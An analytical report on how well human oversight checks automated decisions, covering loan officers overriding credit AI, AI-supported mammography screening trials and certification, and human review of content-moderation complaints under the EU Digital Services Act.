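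In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the researchers varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind a recommendation. Seeing them made evaluators' overrides more accurate but not much more frequent. The algorithm was usually right, and evaluators made decisions worse when they disagreed with it too often. The useful overrides came mainly when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. The article presents the study as evidence for encouraging loan officers to question AI, but a bank that simply told its officers to be more sceptical might get more overrides and worse decisions.

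Lu also reports that the collaboration reduced wrong refusals without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted. This is the result that matters most to applicants, but measuring it requires knowing which refused applicants would have repaid, and Lu does not explain in the interview how the researchers determined this.

Explanations did little for radiologists in the mammography experiment with hand-drawn heatmaps, possibly because the heatmaps looked plausible even when the suggestion was wrong, whereas the credit evaluators could take contradictory reasons as a warning. Evaluators also need information to compare the reasons with. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, another field experiment, evaluators at a large Asian microloan company did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only extensive information or only the machine's explanations. When they had both, they significantly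 reduced defaults.

### Which overrides paid at a Chinese lender

At the company that Chen and colleagues studied, officers made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021. In mid-2023, the company brought in experienced officers to review the AI's recommendations. It did so because a new 24% cap on interest rates had limited how much more the AI could charge risky borrowers, and because it wanted to reach a wider range of small businesses. The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 and does not compare the three periods.

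The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who helped with the application, and can change any part of the recommendation. Officers rarely refuse a loan that the AI has approved, but they often approve one that it recommended refusing. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the study.

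Officers approved an average credit line of 161,846 yuan (roughly $22,000), 27% more than the AI recommended. They charged 14.5% interest instead of the AI's 18.2% and gave borrowers about eight more months to repay. The researchers estimate that the average loan earned 13,153 yuan under the officers' terms and would have earned 12,109 yuan under the AI's, a gain of about 9%. However, the officers reduced the profit on 43% of the loans, and the losses from their worst decisions were far larger than the gains from their best.

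This average gain is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. The researchers could not observe what would have happened on the AI's terms, so they assumed that each borrower would have been just as likely to default. If the AI had refused the loan, they assumed the company would have lent the money to someone else at the average rate. Most of the difference in profit came from loan size. This company recovers nearly all the money it lends, so a larger loan usually brings in more interest. The officers may have earned more mainly because they lent more, without being any better than the AI at recognising good borrowers.

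Comparing different kinds of loan is more informative. Based on the researchers' estimates, the table shows how much more or less the officers added to profit in each circumstance than they did on other loans, in yuan per 100,000 lent.

| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| The officer's notes discuss support from the borrower's family | +460 |
| The notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +440 |
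| The notes are among the longest quarter | +370 |
| An existing client or an acquaintance referred the borrower | +220 |
| The notes discuss the prospects of the business | +220 |
| The officer decided during the busiest hours | −230 |
| The officer decided just before or after a national holiday | −380 |
| The officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | −480 |
| The employee who prepared the application works in a remote area | −600 |
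| The officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | −700 |
| The officer and the borrower come from the same place | −1,000 |
| The borrower also has loans from other lenders | −1,470 |

New information seems to help, as in the bakery example, but asking for the same documents again does not. The harmful circumstances have larger effects than the helpful ones. The hometown result is fairly convincing because officers could not choose their applicants. The results for the notes are less convincing because an officer who has already decided to approve a generous loan may write a longer justification. Chen and colleagues treat repeated requests for documents and the poor results on borrowers with several loans as signs that officers distrust the AI too much, but an officer might also ask for a document because something in the file looks suspicious.

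Officers work under pressure to approve loans, since a large screen in the meeting room shows everyone's progress in real time. The company did not formally judge them on the quality of their loans until July 2024, when it began to give equal weight to the number of approvals and the default rate over the previous 12 months. After this change, information about family support and business prospects added more to profit, and hometown ties and remote locations no longer had a significant effect. But pressure from lagging behind colleagues, fatigue and apparent distrust of the AI did more harm than before. Making officers answer for bad loans may have encouraged them to use what they learned from applicants, but also to trust their own judgment too much.

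### When the machine's advice discriminates

A profitable override or an accurate recommendation can still be unfair. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

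To get applicants whose behaviour they could measure, the researchers asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and play a trust game. In the game, each person received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and could return any amount to the lender. They used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version excluded gender and nationality.

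Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. Bankers decided whom to lend to and received what one of their chosen borrowers had returned. Human resources staff decided whom to hire and earned money according to how many sums one of their recruits had solved. About a third had no AI, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's. Those who saw grades could ignore them. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

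Gaudeul and colleagues found that, despite the warning, professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. Italians also did worse with the generic AI.

This was not because people obeyed the AI, since professionals chose an applicant it graded two points higher than the other only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following its advice. Their overrides did not remove the bias, and their own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one. A bank therefore can't take a high override rate as evidence that its officers are correcting discrimination.

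In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The experiment's main weakness is its artificial task. The professionals saw only six characteristics of each applicant and could not ask questions, so they could not gather the soft information that makes loan officers useful. The small sums in the game are also a poor substitute for having a career or a mortgage at stake.

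Loan officers are not always prejudiced, either. Ayalew, Manian and Sheth (2024), in *Discrimination and Access to Capital*, randomly varied the gender of the business owner in 3,696 evaluations for a national business plan competition in Ethiopia. The owner's gender did not affect the officers' decisions about prizes or about whom to consider for a loan, and the results were precise enough to rule out any meaningful discrimination. Neither result necessarily applies to another country or bank, so a lender needs to measure its own officers' bias.

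Even if loan officers are unbiased, the process can be unfair because of which applications the bank sends them. Sending officers the cases the model is least certain about saves time, but Sargeant and colleagues warn that these may come disproportionately from groups with little credit history in the data. Those applicants would wait longer, and their outcomes would depend more on which officer they got. This could amount to unlawful discrimination under Britain's Equality Act, particularly if the bank hides the model's prediction from the officer, who then decides alone. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the prediction with a yellow flag marking it as uncertain, though they say it is unclear whether this improves decisions.

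In the car-loan experiment, unaided underwriters did worst on the loans that were hardest to predict, which is another reason not to leave officers alone with the uncertain cases. The slider experiment seems to conflict with this, since human judgement helped most with the most opaque firms. Both results make sense if the value of human judgement depends on why a case is uncertain. A supplier may know a small firm personally when the model has almost no data on it, but an underwriter who has the same complicated file as the model has no such advantage.

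### Profit and fairness to the applicant

Most of these studies judge a decision by the lender's profit, but a more profitable decision may be worse for the applicant. The machine's car loans were more profitable than the underwriters' partly because its interest rates were an average of 0.44 percentage points higher, so part of the extra profit came from borrowers.

At the Chinese lender, many borrowers probably benefited along with the company, because officers lent to people the AI would have refused, and at lower rates. But when borrowers fall behind, the company may contact their relatives and business associates to shame them into paying, and if that fails it sues. China does not allow personal bankruptcy. A loan that the company recovers in full can count as a success even if repaying it ruined the borrower.

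The company's data also exclude everyone it refused, because privacy law forbids it to keep their records. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not affect their comparison, since the officer and the AI agreed on nearly all of these applicants. That is reasonable for measuring how much profit officers add, but it leaves open how many creditworthy people both turned away.

None of these field studies examined reviews that applicants requested after a refusal. The Chinese officers spoke to every applicant before deciding, and the most useful parts of their notes came from those conversations. If a bank handles complaints by having an employee recheck the old file and score, the employee has none of that information and little chance of improving on the model.

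## Breast screening with fewer human readings

A breast screening programme, unlike a bank that wrongly refuses a loan, eventually learns about many of the cancers it missed, because the women fall ill or a later mammogram shows the tumour. Researchers can therefore remove a required human check and measure the effect. In Sweden they removed one of the two human readings for most women, and cancers diagnosed between screening rounds did not become measurably more common. European certification now also allows software to report some mammograms without a human reader, but the evidence for that is weaker.

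### What the second reader is for

European screening programmes generally use double reading, in which two radiologists independently examine each woman's images. If either sees something suspicious, German and Swedish programmes hold a consensus meeting to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, European guidelines recommend double reading to keep sensitivity (the share of cancers that screening finds) high.

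The second reader is there to catch cancers that the first one missed, and the meeting limits the false alarms that the two readers produce. In the original Swedish readings that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues reused, at least one reader had flagged 241 of 379 women with cancer and 17 of 379 healthy women. The meetings dismissed 11 of the 17 false alarms, but also 9 of the 241 cancers. Healthy women vastly outnumber women with cancer in ordinary screening, so the meetings spare many more women a false alarm than these figures suggest.

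Unlike a loan officer who has seen the score, the second radiologist does not know the first one's answer and so cannot defer to it. But this independence requires a full extra reading for every woman, when fewer than one in 100 has cancer. Even with double reading, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

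### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether most women's mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to screening supported by Transpara, a commercial AI program. The program scored each exam in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read exams scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

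Transpara's makers calibrate it so that roughly 10% of exams get each score, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. Radiologists should therefore do about 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, or 45% fewer. The measured reduction was 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The table gives the main results. The figures for cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. The other figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026).

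| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Number of invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after screening failed to detect it. MASAI also counted cancers diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

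In the AI group, the software sorted the exams and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who did fewer readings. The trial measured the combined effect of the marks and the fewer readings, so it cannot show that one radiologist without the marks would have done as well as two.

Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) for the AI group. It rose from 74% to 81% mainly because radiologists in that group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening. The group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Random assignment should have made the groups alike, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced before the next round. Radiologists may have found them early, which can make treatment easier, but some might never have caused harm, in which case treating them was unnecessary.

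The position paper favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. But MASAI covered only one screening round, so it could not show whether the AI group had fewer cancers in the next one.

### What the 12% difference establishes

The AI group had 82 interval cancers to the control group's 93, and its rate was 12% lower. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 41% of such trials, yet several news reports attributed the reduction to AI.

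MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. The interval cancer rate in the AI group was an estimated 0.88 times the control group's (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Because even an 18% rise is within the margin, AI-supported screening narrowly passed the test.

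An 18% rise would mean about three more interval cancers for every 10,000 women screened. Whether 44% fewer readings would justify that increase is a judgement about values and staffing.

The margin is also more permissive than it looks, because no reader could have found most interval cancers. In a Swiss study, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists reviewing the earlier mammograms classed only 31% of interval cancers as potentially missed, and the rest had left no visible abnormality. If the same share applied in Sweden, the control group had about 0.55 visible misses per 1,000 women. An 18% rise in all interval cancers would add 0.32 per 1,000. If all of these were visible misses, the number of visible misses would rise by almost 60%. This is the pessimistic end of the range consistent with the data, and the best estimate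 is still a fall in interval cancers.

The 16 radiologists in the trial were mostly experienced, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) notes that the mammography equipment came from a single manufacturer. A programme with less experienced readers or other equipment might get different results. Even so, many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University.

MASAI is good evidence that a programme can drop one of its two required readings for about 90% of exams if software sorts the exams and supports the remaining reader. It does not show that software can read those exams alone, because a radiologist read every one. In AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026), Gommers likewise says that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI.

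### The German study

PRAIM, a much larger study, kept both readers and covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The software came from Vara, a Berlin company that funded the study, according to MedTech Dive. Bunk is one of Vara's founders.

Vara's software labelled 57% of the exams "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. Radiologists using the AI viewer first read these exams without help. If a radiologist judged one unsuspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could then change or keep the decision.

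In effect, the software checked the radiologists' work. It showed alerts for 2,233 exams, and the radiologists accepted 1,077 of them. Of the women, 204 turned out to have cancer, about one for every 11 alerts. Nobody yet knew how many of the rejected alerts had also been right.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same share of women in both groups.

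These figures depend heavily on the adjustment, because the researchers did not assign exams at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each exam, and they could already see the "normal" label. Some read the exams labelled "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which gave the AI group too many easy exams.

The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. To correct for the radiologists' choices, the researchers gave most weight to exams that were about equally likely to be in either group. This increased the difference from 0.4 to 1.0 per 1,000. They had to change their original analysis plan to do this, but they tested the new method in simulations, and a check with a placebo in place of the AI found almost no effect. The correction seems reasonable, but MASAI didn't need one because it assigned participants at random.

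About 0.6 of the additional 1.0 cancers per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and may never spread. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance. The paper could not report interval cancers, which take two to three years to count.

### What radiologists found in exams labelled normal

A programme might leave exams unread if software labels them normal. In PRAIM, radiologists still read all 262,055 such exams. They recalled 3,067 of the women and found cancer in 45.

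| For a programme that screens a million women, at PRAIM's rates | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Exams labelled normal | 567,000 |
| Human readings of those exams | 1,135,000 |
| Cancers found through those readings | 97 |
| Healthy women recalled because of them | 6,500 |
| Cancers found in the whole programme | 6,200 |

On a simple count of errors, having radiologists read these exams makes the results worse, because they corrected 45 wrong labels but needlessly recalled 3,022 women. That is 67 false alarms for each cancer found, compared with fewer than five in the other exams. But a false alarm usually means extra images and some anxious days, and only 168 women in this group had a biopsy before surgery. Many people would accept 67 such recalls to find one cancer.

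The time radiologists spend on these exams is a more serious concern. They spent a mean of 39 seconds in the AI viewer on an exam labelled normal. If every reading took that long, they would have spent about 126 hours per cancer found in this group, not counting consensus meetings. A programme short of radiologists might find more cancers by using those hours elsewhere.

The label may also have made the readings less effective. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams labelled normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a label nor an alert. Those in the AI group found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 exams labelled normal, while those in the control group found 2.3. This could be automation bias, which laboratory studies have found when software leaves a cancer unmarked. However, the numbers are small, and the radiologists' choice of viewer could also explain the difference. The AI group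 recalled slightly more women from these exams, so its radiologists had not simply become reluctant to recall women.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams labelled normal. Detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard double reading, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The comparison with double reading makes leaving exams unread look better than it is, because a programme could use the safety net and still have people read those exams. That combination increased detection by 17.6%, so leaving the exams unread would miss some cancers without finding any others.

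The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining exams just as before. Removing 57% of exams, nearly all of them cancer-free, would more than double the share of cancers among the rest. In the Swedish experiment, readers raised many more false alarms when half the cases on their list were cancers. The increase in the share of cancers would be far smaller here, but it could still affect recalls.

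### Certification without a human reader

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested this kind of sorting on the exams of 31,301 women. It compared standard double reading with a strategy in which exams that the AI system Transpara rated low risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI strategy cut the reading workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about six additional false alarms for each additional cancer.

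*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, from ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara, reports that each exam went through both strategies. Radiologists could therefore still find cancers in exams the software had cleared. This is a sensible way to test the software safely, but it does not show what happens in a programme without that protection.

On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced a European certificate that allows its software to report mammograms it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist must read every other exam. The certificate covers organised population screening but not women who see a doctor about a lump.

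In PRAIM, the software gave each exam a score from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looked, using the woman's earlier mammograms if available. Exams that scored below a cutoff counted as normal. The developers had chosen the cutoff on older German data so that about 60% of exams would fall below it. Under the new certificate, a monitoring system called ATMON sets each site's operating point, which determines how readily the software classifies an exam as normal.

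ATMON is also supposed to detect when the software stops working as expected. Vara says it tracks changes in mammography equipment, the system's technical condition and daily performance signals, as well as cancer detection and recall rates. If these move outside set limits, ATMON switches the site back to full reading by radiologists. Vara's announcements do not give the limits or say how quickly a change in detection would trigger this switch.

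The company presents ATMON as the human oversight that the EU AI Act will require. That is debatable, since ATMON is itself software, but a programme might comply if trained staff can interpret the warnings and stop the system. Those staff would supervise the system's performance, and nobody would be responsible for looking at a particular woman's images.

The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that Vara cites PRAIM as the foundation for the certificate, although PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading and not exams without a reader. Vara has also not named the body that assessed the software. The Next Web does not conclude that the certification is unsound, but advises screening programmes to keep in mind the difference between what PRAIM tested and what was certified.

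The Spanish researchers, who tested a competitor's product, also want safeguards before any programme leaves many exams unread. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes them as calling for automated image quality checks and continuous surveillance of the AI. A radiologist may notice that an image is blurred or leaves out part of the breast, so if no radiologist reads the exam, something else has to catch these problems.

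The European approval of Oxipit's chest X-ray program in 2022 is a precedent for Vara's certificate. The two uses differ in how an error might come to light. A chest X-ray patient often has symptoms and a doctor who is waiting for the result and may investigate further if the patient does not improve. A woman in a screening programme usually feels well and may not have another mammogram for two years.

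No European programme has to use the certificate, and some national guidelines do not permit it. Vara does not expect programmes to switch immediately. According to slides published by the National Academies, US federal mammography rules still do not allow such use, and companies are lobbying to change them.

### How a missed cancer would come to light

A woman whose cancer the software missed would get the same normal result as a healthy woman. She might find a lump months later, or the tumour might show up at her next screening. Doctors could then look at the old mammogram. If it showed no sign of cancer, as in most of the Swiss cases, they could not say that a radiologist would have found the cancer.

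At PRAIM's rates, if radiologists did not read the exams that the software labelled normal, this would delay or prevent detection of about 97 cancers per million women screened, or 1.6% of those the programme finds. This figure excludes cancers that the radiologists would also have missed. It applies to the software and sites in that study, and the software could do worse elsewhere. When researchers connected Google's mammography AI to 12 British screening sites, its scores differed enough from those in earlier tests that the cutoff needed adjusting, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

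Monitoring could reveal a sudden fault of this kind within days. If a new mammography machine made images look healthier to the software, the share of exams it called normal would jump. A smaller loss of accuracy would take much longer to notice. Suppose a site screens 2,000 women a month, about the median in PRAIM, and normally finds 12 cancers. If the software caused half of them to be missed, the fall in detections would stand out from ordinary variation within two months. If it caused one in ten to be missed, the site would need almost three years of data to notice. Even a large fall would take time to confirm, because final diagnosis records can take several months.

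Combining data from many sites would help if they all had the same fault. Vara says that German sites use its software for more than 250,000 screenings a month, which would normally lead to about 1,500 cancer diagnoses. A 10% fall in diagnoses across all the sites would be obvious from one month's data, but a fault at one site could still go unnoticed in the total.

None of these signals would reveal a type of cancer that the software had always missed, because nothing would change. To find it, a programme would have to match its normal results against later cancer diagnoses, which takes years. In MASAI, just over three years passed between the last woman's screening and the publication of the interval cancer results.

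Radiologists could find some of these cancers sooner by reading a random sample of the exams that the software had cleared. In a programme that screens a million women a year, reading 5% of the cleared exams would find about five cancers at PRAIM's rates. If the sample found 15, the programme would have good reason to suspect a problem within a year, though a rise to seven could easily be chance.

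## Human review of complaints on social media platforms

When software deletes a post, the user usually finds out quickly and can object, whereas a woman whose cancer was missed by screening software may not learn of it for two years. In the second half of 2025, EU users of the largest online platforms objected tens of millions of times, and the platforms reversed more than a third of the decisions they reconsidered. That share is far too high for the review to be a simple rubber stamp. But platforms disclose little about how many complaints are read by a person, and outsiders check very few of the complaints that platforms reject.

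### From removal to outside appeal

Facebook removed 923,388 pieces of content in the EU as hateful conduct in the first half of 2025, about half of them automatically, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Across all removals, the automated share was 81%.

When Facebook removes a user's content, it must send the user a statement of reasons that gives the grounds for the removal, discloses any use of automation and explains how to challenge the decision. Platforms also file these statements, without personal data, in a public EU database. Eight large social networks filed 630 million in the second half of 2025 (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*).

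The statements do not reliably show whether a person or software made a decision. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none of theirs as fully automated, although Meta, which owns both, reports extensive automation elsewhere. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as manual and dated them to the day the content was posted, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

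If she complains, Facebook has to reconsider, and the review cannot rely on automation alone. But the reviewer may not know why she objected. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeal process did not let users give explanations or supporting evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The reviewer needs her explanation, because the insult looks like a violation without her reason for quoting it. Some of Meta's reviewers have a tool that highlights slurs, which would draw attention to the insult rather than to that reason. The Chinese loan officers spoke to each applicant, but a moderator who sees only the deleted post has no more information than the software had.

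If Facebook rejects her complaint, she can go to an out-of-court dispute body, an independent organisation certified by a national regulator. She can also go there without complaining to Facebook first. Eleven such bodies now exist, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). They are currently free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Their decisions are not binding, but platforms must engage with them in good faith.

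Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, describes a successful dispute in its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*. Facebook had removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude, although the nipples were blurred in line with Facebook's rules. The photographer submitted a dispute in December 2025, and the centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only. Facebook did so in March 2026.

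### Who reviews complaints, and how fast

Meta said in August 2025 that about 40,000 people worked on safety and security, which covers much more than complaint review. Outside companies do some of the reviewing. Reviewers receive training and often specialise in a region or a type of violation. Meta also audits random samples of decisions by staff and algorithms, but its Facebook report does not include the results.

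The same report states that people process all legal notices about illegal content, apart from duplicates, but it makes no such statement about complaints. The published complaint figures do not show whether a moderator reads every disputed post or mostly approves what software proposes.

The median time to decide a complaint on Facebook and Instagram was 0.9 hours. This is how long users waited, which doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading. The wait could have been short because software made most of the decisions, or because Meta had enough staff to keep up with complaints.

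Meta could afford to have someone read every complaint. Facebook and Instagram received about 15.3 million in the second half of 2025. At one minute each, reading them would take 255,000 hours, or about 300 people each reviewing for 140 hours a month. At five minutes each, it would take about 1,500 people. Both numbers are small compared with a workforce of 40,000, so the volume of complaints alone is not a convincing reason to automate the review.

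### How many complaints succeed

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the figures in reports that very large platforms filed for July to December 2025. The services that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed the original decision in 17.7 million of them (39%). The table shows the main services.

| Service | Complaints, in millions | Share reversed |
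|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 | 46% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3 | 36% |
| YouTube | 7.0 | 10% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 | 90% |
| Shein | 0.5 | 94% |
| Amazon | 0.4 | 67% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 | 12% |

The overall reversal rate is somewhat too high for social media because it includes online shops that reverse most of the decisions their sellers contest. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube together reversed about 13.2 million decisions after 37.7 million complaints, or 35%. YouTube reversed fewer than one in ten, a much lower rate than TikTok's.

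Over a longer period, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed against 165 million decisions and that platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. Maynard's rate of 39% would fall to 28% if it included the 17.8 million complaints that Google Search received in the second half of 2025, for which it disclosed no outcomes. The Commission does not explain in its announcement how it treated such complaints, so the difference between 30% and 39% does not necessarily mean that complaints have become more successful.

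How often complaints succeed also depends on what they are about. The next table uses Facebook's figures for the first half of 2025. The percentages are approximate because some of the successful complaints date from an earlier period.

| Reason for the complaint | Complaints | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed content for nudity or sexual activity | 396,344 | 55% |
| Facebook removed content as hateful conduct | 197,216 | 12% |
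| Facebook removed content, all reasons | 2,253,559 | 35% |
| Facebook closed an account | 3,802,328 | 23% |
| Facebook left up content that the user had reported | 1,942,363 | 10% |
| Facebook left up business content, such as an advert, that the user had reported | 306,193 | 0.3% |

The woman's chances were therefore much worse than the 35% average suggests. Nudity complaints may succeed more often because a reviewer can see whether a picture shows what the rule forbids, while a hate speech decision often depends on the speaker's purpose. Another possible reason is that the software makes more mistakes about nudity.

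Facebook's review of complaints about adverts looks most like a rubber stamp. It removed business content after only 803 of 306,193 complaints from people who had reported that content. Many of these people may have disliked an advert that broke no rule. But if even 5% of the rejected complaints were justified, Facebook corrected only about one in 20 of its mistakes.

### What a reversal rate can show

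A reversal rate is as ambiguous as an approval rate. A platform that reverses 40% of contested decisions may have made many bad decisions and corrected them, or made mostly good ones and reversed too many of them. The rate also does not show that people corrected the software, because a second program could have made some of the reversals.

TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, and automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. TikTok reported that 97.6% of these automated decisions were accurate, which implies about 2.5 million mistakes. Yet it reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints.

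Part of the gap arises because users can also contest other measures, such as account suspensions. Trujillo and colleagues count 259 million actions that TikTok took on its own initiative under its own rules. If 2.4% of all these actions were wrong, TikTok would have made 6.2 million mistakes, still fewer than the reversals. Complaints about content that TikTok left up might account for the rest. Otherwise, TikTok's first decisions were wrong more often than it reported, or its reviewers restored a lot of material that broke the rules.

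Reversal rates cover only contested decisions, so the share of all removals that were wrong could fall anywhere in a wide range. In the first half of 2025, Facebook restored about 786,000 pieces of content after complaints, or 3.3% of the 23.8 million it removed. Assuming reviewers were always right, about 3% of removals were mistakes if everyone who didn't complain had broken the rules, and 35% were mistakes if those users had been wronged as often as the ones who complained. The first estimate is too low, and the second is probably too high because people who know they posted spam have less reason to complain.

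Meta publishes a related measure, the share of automated actions that it later overturned. This was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary user content on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with Italian at 23.1%. The software may be worse at Italian than at Slovenian, or Italians may complain more. Meta cautions that not every restored item was a mistake and that some mistaken actions remain in place.

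Platforms can also affect who complains. The Digital Services Act lets them suspend users who repeatedly file baseless complaints, and YouTube issued about 1.5 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025. YouTube's published totals don't show whether these complaints were baseless. If spammers appeal every removal, suspending them is sensible, and their appeals would help explain YouTube's low reversal rate. But if YouTube labels justified complaints as baseless, the suspensions keep further justified complaints out of the statistics.

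Comparisons between platforms need particular caution. The EU introduced common reporting templates in July 2025, but Trujillo and colleagues found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness at all eight platforms they examined. Some appeals also never led to a decision, so a rate based on all complaints will differ from one based only on those the platform decided.

### What outsiders find when they look

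To tell whether internal review is a rubber stamp, regulators would need to know how often outsiders disagree with the decisions it upholds. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 complaints, reverses 350 decisions and upholds 650. If outsiders found that 10% of the upheld decisions were wrong, the reviewers would have caught 350 of 415 errors, or 84%. If half of the upheld decisions were wrong, they would have caught 350 of 675, or 52%. Both calculations assume that every reversal was correct, so outsiders would have to check some reversals too.

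No platform or dispute body publishes this figure for a representative sample. The closest evidence comes from the outside dispute bodies, but some of their cases never went through internal review, and few users take cases to them. In the second half of 2025, very large platforms reported 14,989 out-of-court disputes, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided.

Maynard calculates that the platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision. Many of these losses probably came from missing evidence, so the figure is weaker evidence of poor internal review than it appears. If a platform does not supply the disputed content, a dispute body may decide for the user without having seen it.

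Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made more than 10,200 decisions, taking an average of 65 days. In 7,378 of them, the platform had not provided the content and the user won by default. Appeals Centre Europe examined the content in only 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714, or 59%. Counting the default decisions would raise that rate to 88%, close to the 85.5% in the platforms' reports.

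The 59% combines several kinds of dispute. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 52% of the removals it examined and 63% of the decisions to leave content up. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech or promote media diversity brought nearly half of the disputes over content left up. They can pick clear violations, so the 63% probably overstates how often platforms are wrong when an ordinary user reports something.

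Facebook restored content after about 12% of complaints about hate speech removals, while Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 45% of the hate speech removals it examined on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. This rough comparison suggests that internal reviewers leave many wrong removals in place. But Appeals Centre Europe examined only 77 such removals, and people with strong complaints may be more likely to seek an outside decision. Its reviewers can also be wrong about whether a post broke a platform's rules.

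The evidence is thinnest for account suspensions, which can cause users to lose their contacts, photographs or income. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could examine fewer than 150, because platforms rarely supplied the content that led to the suspension. It disagreed with the platform in 35% of the cases it examined. Meta provided content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases.

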